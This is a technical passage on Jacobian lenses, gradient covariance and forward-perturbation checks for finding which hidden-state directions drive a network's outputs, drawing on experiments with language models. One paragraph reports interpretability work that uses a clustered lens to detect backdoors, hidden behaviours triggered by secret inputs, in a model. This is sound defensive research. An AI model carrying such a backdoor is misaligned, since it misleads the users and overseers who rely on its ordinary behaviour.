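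- The magnitude a is the average length of the response to a small nudge along v, over all contexts and later positions.
- The lag coherence, between 0 and 1, is low if the response changes direction from one later position to the next.
- The context coherence, also between 0 and 1, is low if the response differs between contexts.

Suppose a direction v has a magnitude of 1, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.2. Its weight in the lens is the product of the three, which is only 0.1. Low coherence does not reduce the response measured by the gradient covariance G, averaged over the same contexts and positions. The root-mean-square response, √(vᵀGv), is never smaller than the average magnitude, so here it is at least 1.

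Ostrow and colleagues give an example with two directions. A nudge along the first always produces the same response, while a nudge along the second produces an equally strong response whose sign alternates from token to token and flips at random between contexts. The mean Jacobian contains only the first direction, but both have the same eigenvalue in the gradient covariance. A language model could contain directions like the second because earlier text can reverse the meaning of what follows, as in their example of a prompt containing the statement that today is "opposite day". A direction's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

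### The cost of a vocabulary-sized output

Backpropagating from the final residual stream takes 4,096 backward passes per sequence, compared with 50,000 for backpropagating each of 50,000 token scores separately. The scores depend on the earlier layers only through that vector, so by the chain rule one can multiply by U afterwards. The lens makes one approximation here by omitting the context-dependent derivative of the final normalisation and normalising J̄h instead.

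Random output projections of the token scores can use the same shortcut. Before backpropagating, one multiplies the random weights by Uᵀ and by the derivative of the normalisation. This adds one matrix-vector product to each pass.

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates the mean Jacobian from random projections of the final residual stream. It averages the product of each projection's weighting c and the projection's gradient. One pass covers every layer and position, but the estimate is noisy. At n = 4,096, reducing the error to 10% would take about 410,000 passes, even if the Jacobian were the same in every context. That many passes would be enough to compute the exact Jacobians for 100 sequences.

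Estimating the gradient covariance takes far fewer passes if its effective rank is low, but one would have to draw a new c for each output position.

Some uses need only the effect of a single direction, not the full matrix J̄. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes this effect with JVPs, each of which takes a constant number of passes instead of n. Its method differentiates twice, so it can't use the fused attention routines that speed up most models.

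Reading the lens can also take little compute. Scoring all 50,000 tokens takes about 205 million multiplications per position and layer, while scoring 100 chosen tokens with stored lens vectors takes about 410,000. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, finds that monitoring a small set of tokens adds almost nothing to the compute needed to generate text.

### Swapping and removing lens directions

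Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by changing the residual stream and letting the model continue. In their main intervention, a swap, they measure how much of the activation lies along the lens vectors of two tokens, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

In one test, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to identify the animal first, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

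This test is more informative than swapping the word the model is about to output, since a lens vector raises the score of its own token by construction. However, the "spider" vector might still contain part of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' vectors at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

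They also compared the lens directions with the rest of the activation. They estimated a vector for each of many concepts without using the lens, by recording the residual stream after a request to describe the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

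In this experiment, the prompt asked the model to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same length before swapping:

| Direction of the swap | New item among the model's five likeliest outputs |
|---|---|
| The tokens' own lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

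Without the equal lengths, the remainder would have had an advantage because it is larger. Gurnee and colleagues then repeated the remainder swap while holding the components along the relevant lens vectors at their original values in every layer. The effect fell to zero, so even the 5% had come from later layers adding the concept back into the lens directions.

A similar experiment on 90 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept, gave a less extreme result. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When the lens amounts were held fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

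Other swaps were less reliable. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the subjects of simple factual questions, the answer for the new subject ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and those between number words in none. Failures were most common where the lens had detected little of the original concept. The model may store small numbers in directions that don't match any single token, or compute with them in a way the lens doesn't detect.

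To test the directions together, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them over the widest band reduced accuracy almost to zero on the questions with an intermediate step. Scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

On the multi-step questions, removing a concept's Jacobian-lens direction also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies U directly to an intermediate layer, and the tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to predict the final output. Both predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens did, so a direction that predicts the output well is not necessarily one that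 the model uses to compute it.

These results come from large commercial models, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the results depend on model size. A forum post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

### How much of the variance the lens directions explain

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 lens vectors in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions, so they can span the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore measure how much of an activation a few lens vectors can reproduce. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors typically contribute more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain.

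In the category experiment, 6–7% of a concept's variance accounted for nearly all of its effect on what the model named, and PCA could easily have missed that small component. This is strong evidence against using variance to judge relevance. Ostrow and colleagues explain why the two should have no fixed relation. In their two-direction example, the consistent direction can have any share of the variance between 0 and 100% without changing any of the Jacobians.

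The other 90% also affects the output, however. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and swapped the lens vector for that language's name with the vector for another's. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Other directions must therefore carry the information it uses to write Spanish, so the 10% is not an estimate of the size of the observability subspace.

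The number of dimensions that the lens vectors span also changes with depth. In roughly the first third of the network, most of their variance lies in a small subspace, while in the middle layers they span most of the residual stream. The early layers may have few directions that affect the output, or they may have many whose effects vary so much with context that averaging cancels them out. Computing a gradient covariance at the same layers would distinguish these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack readable content or the lens fails to detect it.

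### Exact Jacobians in four open models

Ostrow and colleagues computed individual Jacobians for four language models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B). They used 96 prompts from 16 sources, including Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, mathematics, news, poems, contracts and recipes. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians, eight per prompt, from the middle layer at one position to the last layer at the next.

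Measuring effects at the next position makes it easier to see which directions the model passes on, because a change can reach that position only through attention. At the same position, the residual stream carries every direction forward unless later layers cancel it, so the Jacobian includes the identity matrix and almost every direction has some effect.

Ostrow and colleagues compared the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, and its singular vectors, with those of the mean Jacobian. In all four models, the mean differed markedly from the individual Jacobians. The mean's spectrum therefore does not show how many directions matter in a typical context.

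They illustrate the problem with matrices that all have the same singular values but assign them to different directions. Suppose that half the contexts have the Jacobian diag(1, 0.1) and the other half have diag(0.1, 1). Each Jacobian has one strong and one weak direction, but their mean, diag(0.55, 0.55), is equally strong in both directions.

The gradient covariance is also flat in this example, with both eigenvalues at 0.505, because each direction matters in half the contexts.

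Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the individual spectra. The exponent of a power law strongly affects how many directions matter. If a model has 4,096 dimensions and the k-th singular value is proportional to 1/k, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ fall as 1/k², the effective rank is about 1.6, and six directions account for 90% of the eigenvalues' sum. If the singular values instead fall as 1/√k, the effective rank is only about 9, but reaching 90% takes about 1,700 directions. A moderate number of gradients could find the leading directions in both cases, but the observability subspace at the 90% threshold would be small only in the first.

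The distance between positions matters too. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobian energy, which measures the size of the effects, is concentrated in a few pairs of positions. Most of these pair a position with itself or involve certain influential positions. The paper's proposed lens keeps only the highest-energy pairs and treats the others as noise. That may make the readings clearer, but an observability analysis can't discard weak effects in advance, because some directions may act only through them.

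### Testing the coherence theory

The three-factor formula is exact, but it does not identify which features of a trained language model have high coherence. Ostrow and colleagues tested its predictions on two-layer transformers of width 128, trained on artificial sequences. Three hidden variables generated each sequence, and the researchers could control how long each variable persisted, how fast it cycled through its values and how consistently the tokens represented it.

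When the variables differed only in persistence, the lens ranked the most persistent first in every trained network. When they differed in speed, it ranked the slowest first in every network at the first layer tested, and in all but one at the second. The theory also gives the size of the speed effect in an ideal predictor. If half of a variable's influence carries over from one token to the next, a variable that makes a quarter turn through its cycle at each token has 45% of the lens weight of a static one, and a variable that makes a half turn has 33%.

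In the last test, the tokens showed some variables with their values reversed part of the time. The lens again ranked the variables in the predicted order. However, the variable whose values were reversed half the time had zero context coherence in the ideal predictor but a much higher value in the transformers. A network may learn to represent a feature consistently even when its inputs do not, in which case the lens would miss less than the theory suggests. Ostrow and colleagues tested this only in toy models, so how much the lens misses in a large language model remains to be measured.

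They also propose a lens for effects that oscillate. It weights the responses at later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency, instead of averaging them equally. If the wave changes sign at every token, an effect that does the same adds up. This recovers directions with low lag coherence, but an effect that reverses at random between contexts still averages to zero.

### Averaging within clusters

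Averaging separately over contexts in which the model behaves similarly can also reduce cancellation. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a mean Jacobian for each, and adds the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose the weights so that the lens would reveal the intermediate step in a set of test questions. They also replaced ordinary backpropagation with a modified backward pass that reduces noise.

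Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger. They compared a model's weights before and after backdoor training, took the directions that had changed most, and used the lens to translate them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the J++-lens ranked a word describing the backdoor higher than the original lens did. The results were mixed when the directions came from differences in activations instead of weights. The J++-lens differs from the original in the clusters, the fitted weights and the backward pass, so the improvement can't be attributed to the clusters alone.

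For observability, it would be better to keep the cluster means separate. If J̄ᵢ is the mean Jacobian of cluster i and pᵢ is the cluster's share of the contexts, the gradient covariance is the sum of pᵢJ̄ᵢᵀJ̄ᵢ plus the average variation within the clusters. In the earlier example y = u·h, where u is +1 or −1, two clusters that separated the signs would have means of +1 and −1. The squares of these means, weighted by the clusters' shares, sum to the correct value of 1, whereas adding the means themselves with equal weights gives zero again.

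Clusters help only if they separate contexts with opposite effects. The J++-lens clusters contexts by their activation at one position, but the sign of an effect may depend on later text. No clustering of that activation can separate contexts that differ only in the later text.

### Linear maps for single prompts

Some researchers avoid averaging by writing the model's computation on one prompt as a linear map. In a comment on the lens, Golden notes that this map is exact for networks made of rectified linear units and linear layers without biases. For example, if y = max(0, 2h) and h = 3, the Jacobian is 2, and multiplying it by h gives the output, 6.

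Transformers also contain normalisation, attention and often gates that multiply one signal by another. Treating the normalisation factors, attention weights and gates as constants during the backward pass gives an exact linear map, called the "detached Jacobian", which reproduces the model's output when multiplied by the input. Golden (2025) found that these maps are low-dimensional for single prompts, with a few singular directions accounting for most of each map.

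But a map can reproduce the output without describing how the output responds to small changes in the state. In the gated network y = h₁h₂ from the section on nonlinear theory, treating h₁ as a constant gate gives the detached Jacobian (0, h₁). Multiplying it by the state gives the correct output, h₁h₂. But the true Jacobian is (h₂, h₁), so the detached version misses the effect of changing unit 1.

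The same caution applies to a variant of the Jacobian lens in which Gurnee and colleagues held the attention pattern fixed. This variant sometimes gave directions with larger causal effects, but it leaves out any direction that acts by changing which positions the model attends to.

The observability subspace over many prompts can also be large even when the map for each prompt is low-dimensional, as in the early layers of the MNIST classifier. Estimating the size of that subspace for a language model requires averaging the true JᵀJ over many prompts and checking whether the estimated dimension keeps rising as more prompts are added.

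## Checks by direct perturbation, and where gradients mislead

A gradient subspace predicts the effect of very small perturbations to the hidden state. For a perturbation of length ε along a unit vector v, the predicted squared change in the outputs, averaged over contexts, is ε²vᵀGv, where G is the gradient covariance. This formula is exact only in the limit as ε goes to zero. Using forward perturbations doesn't remove this limitation by itself, since the theorem that Boyacıoğlu and colleagues use to establish observability from perturbed runs also concerns perturbations that shrink to zero. An intervention meant to change a network's answer needs a much larger perturbation, and only a forward run with a perturbation of that size shows whether the prediction still holds.

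### A test protocol

The test needs trajectories that played no part in estimating the subspace:

1. Split the trajectories into two estimation sets and a held-out set. Estimate an r-dimensional subspace from each estimation set, and a third from both together.
2. Measure the principal angles between the first two subspaces.
3. Pick states from the held-out trajectories and run the network from each one without a push.
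4. Draw random unit vectors inside the combined subspace, in its orthogonal complement, and in the whole hidden space.
5. Push each state along each vector at several lengths, from about 1% of the typical distance between hidden states in different contexts up to the full distance. Keep the inputs and random seeds unchanged.
6. Sum the squared output changes over the horizon, divide by ε², and compare the average with the predicted vᵀGv.

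The held-out set guards against exaggerated eigenvalues. In the earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 1, the largest eigenvalue estimated from 50 random projections was about 2.1. Perturbing states from the sample used for the estimate could partly repeat that error.

To compute the principal angles, let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. Identical subspaces give angles of zero, while two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space typically give angles above 84°. Small angles mean that the sample was large enough, but they are not evidence about the effects of large perturbations, because both sets of gradients would miss the same switched-off unit.

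With four push lengths and three vectors of each kind, each state takes 36 pushed rollouts and one without a push. Twenty states take 740 rollouts, less than a fifth of the 4,097 in a one-sided sweep of a single state. The test needs so few because it measures the average effect of each group of directions, and the number of random draws needed for an average doesn't depend on n. The sweep has to measure every coordinate because it starts without candidate directions.

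Comparing the average effect of a push inside the subspace with the average in the complement can fail to reveal a missed direction. Suppose the ten eigenvalues inside the subspace add up to 9 and the other 4,086 add up to 1. The average squared effect of a small push, per unit of squared length, is then 0.9 inside the subspace and about 0.00024 in the complement. If the subspace had missed an additional direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9, the complement's average would rise only to about 0.00047, which is still tiny next to 0.9. A better check is to multiply the complement's average by 4,086 and compare the result with the predicted total of 1. Sixty random vectors, three for each of the twenty states, give this total with a sampling error of roughly 18% in the worst case, where one direction accounts for all of it. Variation between states adds to that error.

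In a wide network, the unrestricted random vectors are nearly the same as those drawn from the complement. With r = 10 and n = 4,096, only 0.24% of an unrestricted vector's squared length lies inside the subspace on average. Unrestricted vectors are more informative when r is a large fraction of n, as in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the share would be 37%. For a small r, the leading principal components are a more demanding control, because pushes along them resemble the network's normal activity.

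### Checking the gradient code

A smaller forward test can catch programming errors before the main test begins. *JLence*, an independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens on four open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiplied the computed Jacobian by a vector and compared the result with a two-sided finite difference along the same vector. The two agreed to within 0.5–2.1%. The check also ruled out a known fault in Apple's graphics software that silently returns a Jacobian of zeros.

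The step size needed adjusting for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. The error rose from 0.5% with a step of 0.1 to 7% with a step of 0.01 and 33% with a step of 0.001, because of rounding even in 32-bit arithmetic. A mismatch at one step size is therefore weak evidence that the Jacobian is wrong, and several step sizes are worth trying.

Agreement at these steps verifies the code but does not establish what a large intervention along the same directions will do. In the reproduction, removing the 40 leading lens directions from an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B reduced its multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it by 31.8%. The first drop is therefore not strong evidence that the model reasons with those directions. Subspaces of equal dimension can contain very different shares of the activation, so a stricter comparison would also equalise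 how far each removal moves the hidden state.

### Saturated units and attention weights

A saturated unit has a gradient close to zero even though a large push can change its value completely. Take y = tanh(h) at h = 4, where the derivative is about 0.0013:

| Push on h | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.00013 | −0.00015 | 1.1 |
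| −1 | −0.0013 | −0.0043 | 3.2 |
| −2 | −0.0027 | −0.035 | 13 |
| −4 | −0.0054 | −0.999 | 186 |

For a push of +4, the gradient instead overestimates the change, predicting 0.0054 when the actual change is 0.0007. It is therefore best to record positive and negative pushes separately.

If the unit is saturated in every sampled context, it contributes about 0.000002 to the gradient covariance and drops out of the subspace. If it is near zero in a tenth of the contexts, it contributes close to 0.1. Sampling more varied contexts can therefore restore the unit to the subspace, if the network ever leaves the saturated range.

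Transformers have a similar problem in attention, where a softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001, raising the score by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5, while the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.007.

Averaging the gradient along the path of the push corrects both cases. For the push of −4 on the tanh unit, the derivatives at h = 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 average to about 0.249. Multiplying by −4 gives −0.997, almost exactly the true change. However, every push needs its own set of forward and backward passes, whereas a single ordinary gradient covers all directions.

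To estimate a whole subspace, one can instead add a random perturbation of the intended size to each sampled state and compute the gradient there by backpropagation. This takes about as many passes per gradient as before, but the covariance may then include gradients from states that the network never reaches.

### Kinks and discrete choices

For the earlier unit y = max(0, h − 0.1), the first and second derivatives are both zero at h = 0, so no correction based on derivatives at that point can detect the kink at h = 0.1, where the unit switches on. The average gradient at four evenly spaced points along a push of 0.2 does predict the correct change of 0.1, because two of the points lie beyond the kink.

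Gradients miss effects that pass through discrete choices. For example, a language model might score two candidate words at 5.00 and 4.99 and always write the one with the higher score. Backpropagation treats the written word as fixed, so the gradients include a push's effect on the scores but not its effect through the choice of word. A push that raises the second word's score by 0.02 relative to the first changes the word, and possibly the rest of the text. One can measure the omitted effect by running each push twice, once with the original words forced and once with the model free to choose, which doubles the number of rollouts.

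The same problem arises in simulations of colliding objects. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, cites an analysis by Suh and colleagues in which gradients lost their usual advantage over forward perturbations when contacts were stiff or discontinuous.

### Gradients that vanish over long horizons

A gradient that shrinks over many steps may accurately reflect a small effect. A linear unit that keeps 90% of its value at each step retains 0.003% after 100 steps, so its tiny gradient correctly predicts the effect of a perturbation of any size.

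When a network stores a fact in one of two stable states, the gradient can be close to zero even though the memory is permanent. Let h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), with the unit's value as the output. The unit settles at about 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there indefinitely. At either value, the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one is about 0.17, so the gradient across ten steps is about 0.00000002. But a push of −1.1 from the upper state takes the unit below zero. It then settles at the lower state, and every output from then on is about 1.9 lower than it would have been.

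Shortening the horizon gives the unit a visible gradient again, but it also excludes the late outputs for which the memory may matter. Another option is to compute a separate covariance for each lag and rescale them all to the same trace, so that immediate effects don't dominate delayed ones. But rescaling also enlarges negligible effects, as in the linear unit, and it can't show how large a perturbation must be to flip a stored value. Measuring that requires finite perturbations at the storage step and rollouts that reach the late outputs.

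### Gradients that explode in chaotic dynamics

In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent. At a rate of 0.1 per step, a small displacement grows about 22,000-fold in 100 steps. The gradient would then predict that a push of 0.001 changes the output by about 22, but outputs limited to values between −1 and 1 can change by at most 2. The derivative can be exact and still predict the effects only of pushes far smaller than 0.001.

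Metz and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced the failure to the spectrum of the system's Jacobian and gave criteria for when to expect it. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that loss gradients diverge when a recurrent network's states converge to a chaotic attractor. Their result covers the common recurrent architectures, including LSTMs, so gates do not prevent this divergence. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) showed that the Jacobian and adjoint state also exploded in size as the horizon increased in a continuous-depth network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos.

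Some systems with abrupt events don't have this problem. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* describes a simulated chain launched at a wall from starting points that differed by a millionth. The spread of the gradients stopped growing when the chain bounced once and left, but kept growing when a second wall made it bounce repeatedly.

The main danger with a gradient covariance is that a few trajectories dominate it. If 99 sampled gradients have length 1 and one has length 1,000, that one accounts for 99.99% of the trace, and the leading direction is essentially its direction. Ordinary differences in growth rate produce such imbalances. After 100 steps, a gradient with an exponential growth rate of 0.1 per step has a squared length about 22,000 times that of one with a rate of 0.05.

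The most direct remedy is to shorten the horizon, although the analysis then misses later effects. If a push of length ε grows at rate λ and the outputs can change by at most D, the linear prediction fails after about ln(D/ε)/λ steps at the latest. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is 46 steps for a push of 0.01 and 23 steps for a push of 0.1.

Another way to prevent exploding gradients is to keep the long horizon but cut the backward pass partway. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) analyses simulators trained over many steps and finds that cutting the gradients between steps prevents the explosion but makes the gradients inaccurate. The inaccuracy grows with the square of the number of steps, while the cut gradients grow only linearly. A shorter horizon, by contrast, keeps the gradients exact for the outputs it includes.

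One can also clip long gradients, scaling them down to a maximum length. With a maximum of 2, the extreme gradient in the example above would account for about 4% of the trace. But a long gradient may come from a context in which a small push has a large effect, and clipping hides that context. A few forward runs with very small pushes can show whether the sensitivity is real.

Normalising every gradient to length 1 gives all contexts equal weight, including those in which the outputs hardly respond, and distorts the spectrum. If J has singular values of 10 and 1, the eigenvalues of G are 100 and 1, but normalised random projections give eigenvalues of about 0.91 and 0.09. The ratio drops from 100 to 10, so the eigenvalues no longer predict the size of an output change.

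The subspace can still be useful at moderate horizons when the dynamics are chaotic, as the burst forecasts for the Kolmogorov flow showed. Zolman and colleagues attribute the change in that flow's modes at longer horizons to saturation, with gradients increasingly reflecting the states the flow visits most of the time.

### Directions that the network never visits

A network can be sensitive to a direction it makes little use of, because its activations barely vary along that direction. Suppose the outputs are y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = 100h₂, and the two units have standard deviations of 1 and 0.001. The gradient covariance gives the second unit 10,000 times the weight of the first, but in normal operation the first unit moves its output by about 1 and the second by about 0.1.

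A push of length 1 along h₂ would be a thousand times h₂'s normal variation. In a nonlinear network, such a push could activate routes that normal states do not. In a related experiment, *Whose Effect Is It?* compares two ways of swapping in a language model's hidden state from another prompt, either the whole state or only its component along a learned direction. The whole-state swap kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. But the part of the learned-direction swap's effect that bypassed the intended route ran largely through the attention weights. Swapping along a learned direction can change attention scores much more than swapping natural states does, so a large effect along that direction may be a poor guide to how the network normally operates.

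One can keep each perturbation within the range in which the hidden state normally varies along that direction, or replace the component along that direction with its value from another context. Even then, the resulting combination of components may be unusual.

Balancing against the state covariance, as in CoBRAS, also corrects the ranking. In the two-unit example, the balanced scores are 1 for the first unit and 0.01 for the second. The balancing modes are combinations of recorded states, so pushes along them stay within the span of normal activity, as with the controllers in the extreme-event study. But balancing may drop a direction that only rare inputs excite, so anyone studying unusual inputs should keep the unbalanced ranking as well.

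### Attribution patching against activation patching

Transformer researchers have compared gradient estimates with forward interventions on a large scale. In activation patching, they replace the activation a of one component, such as an attention head, a single neuron or a whole layer's output, with its value a + δ from a contrasting prompt. They then rerun the rest of the model and record the change in a chosen output score. Attribution patching estimates this change as the dot product of δ and the gradient of the score with respect to a. That gradient is a VJP for one output in one context, so the errors of attribution patching are direct evidence of how far the gradients in an observability analysis can be trusted for perturbations of realistic size.

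Activation patching takes one forward pass per component, while attribution patching covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass (Nanda, *Attribution Patching*). On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, so patching each one would take 2.7 billion forward passes (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

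Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention, which they corrected by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. This correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution to the gradient set to zero, and average the absolute estimates. They also recommend patching the highest-ranked components exactly to remove false positives.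 For the remaining components, they recommend patching random groups to bound the effects that the gradients missed. These random groups serve the same purpose as perturbations in the orthogonal complement.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. They then added the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, either once for the whole change or in five smaller steps along the path. The table shows the errors, in per cent, for some of the combinations:

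| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, completing a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The single step for Pythia-410M on the name task more than doubled the error, because the change was too large for a second-order approximation around the starting point. For the tanh unit at h = 4, the second-order estimate for a push of −4 is −0.027, which is better than the first-order estimate of −0.005 but still far from the actual change of −0.999.

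The errors on the factual task are harder to explain. Integrating the gradient along the whole path gives the exact change for any smooth function. But when Zhang and Wang tested this method on the three smaller models, using ten points along the path, they still found errors of 32–64% on that task. Either the score changes abruptly between the points, or the gradient calculation and the forward intervention do not measure quite the same thing. Using more points would help distinguish these explanations.

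Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds, not from the nonlinearity of the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Checking whether individual units are saturated is therefore not enough.

Dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the gradient estimate gives a warning score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such errors. The score also flagged an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, though it would miss the switched-off rectified linear unit.

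Collecting more gradients does not remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Averaging over contexts removes random noise but not this bias. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

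Their correction patches a small, representative sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample. In Gemma-2-9B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons, 256 exact measurements per layer reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to verify only the largest estimates. Estimating the shift from the largest estimates instead of a representative sample made the results worse in eight of nine settings. For the same reason, a test of a gradient subspace should use random vectors inside it and not just the leading eigenvectors.

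Corrections from other prompts are riskier. They reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

How well attribution patching agrees with activation patching also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one, π0.5, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for changes to the direction named in an instruction, but activation patching measured a negative effect.

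Gradients are better for finding important components than for measuring their effects. On GPT-2's name task, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important attention heads despite its 18% error. By analogy, a gradient subspace may contain the right directions even when its eigenvalues poorly predict the effects of large perturbations.

### A forward sweep inside the subspace

If the test shows that the subspace is right but the predicted sizes are wrong, a two-sided forward sweep restricted to the subspace can replace the eigenvalues. The sweep pushes the state in both directions along each of r perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, instead of along every hidden unit. The eigenvectors of the resulting r by r empirical Gramian give a new ranking for pushes of the size used. With r = 10, this takes 20 rollouts per state for each push size, or 80 for four sizes. A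 full two-sided sweep of 4,096 units takes 8,192 rollouts per state for a single size.

One can also test directions outside the subspace that gradients are likely to miss, such as units that were saturated in most contexts or the leading principal components. Each added direction takes two rollouts per perturbation size. The two-sided difference cancels any effect that is the same for positive and negative pushes. For example, if y = h² and h = 0, pushes of +1 and −1 both raise the output by 1, so their difference is zero. Comparing each pushed run with the unpushed one reveals such effects and requires only one more rollout per state.

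The new ranking also assumes that the effects of separate pushes add up. In a nonlinear network, pushing along two of the vectors together may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects. The leading mixture therefore needs its own pair of rollouts before anyone relies on it.
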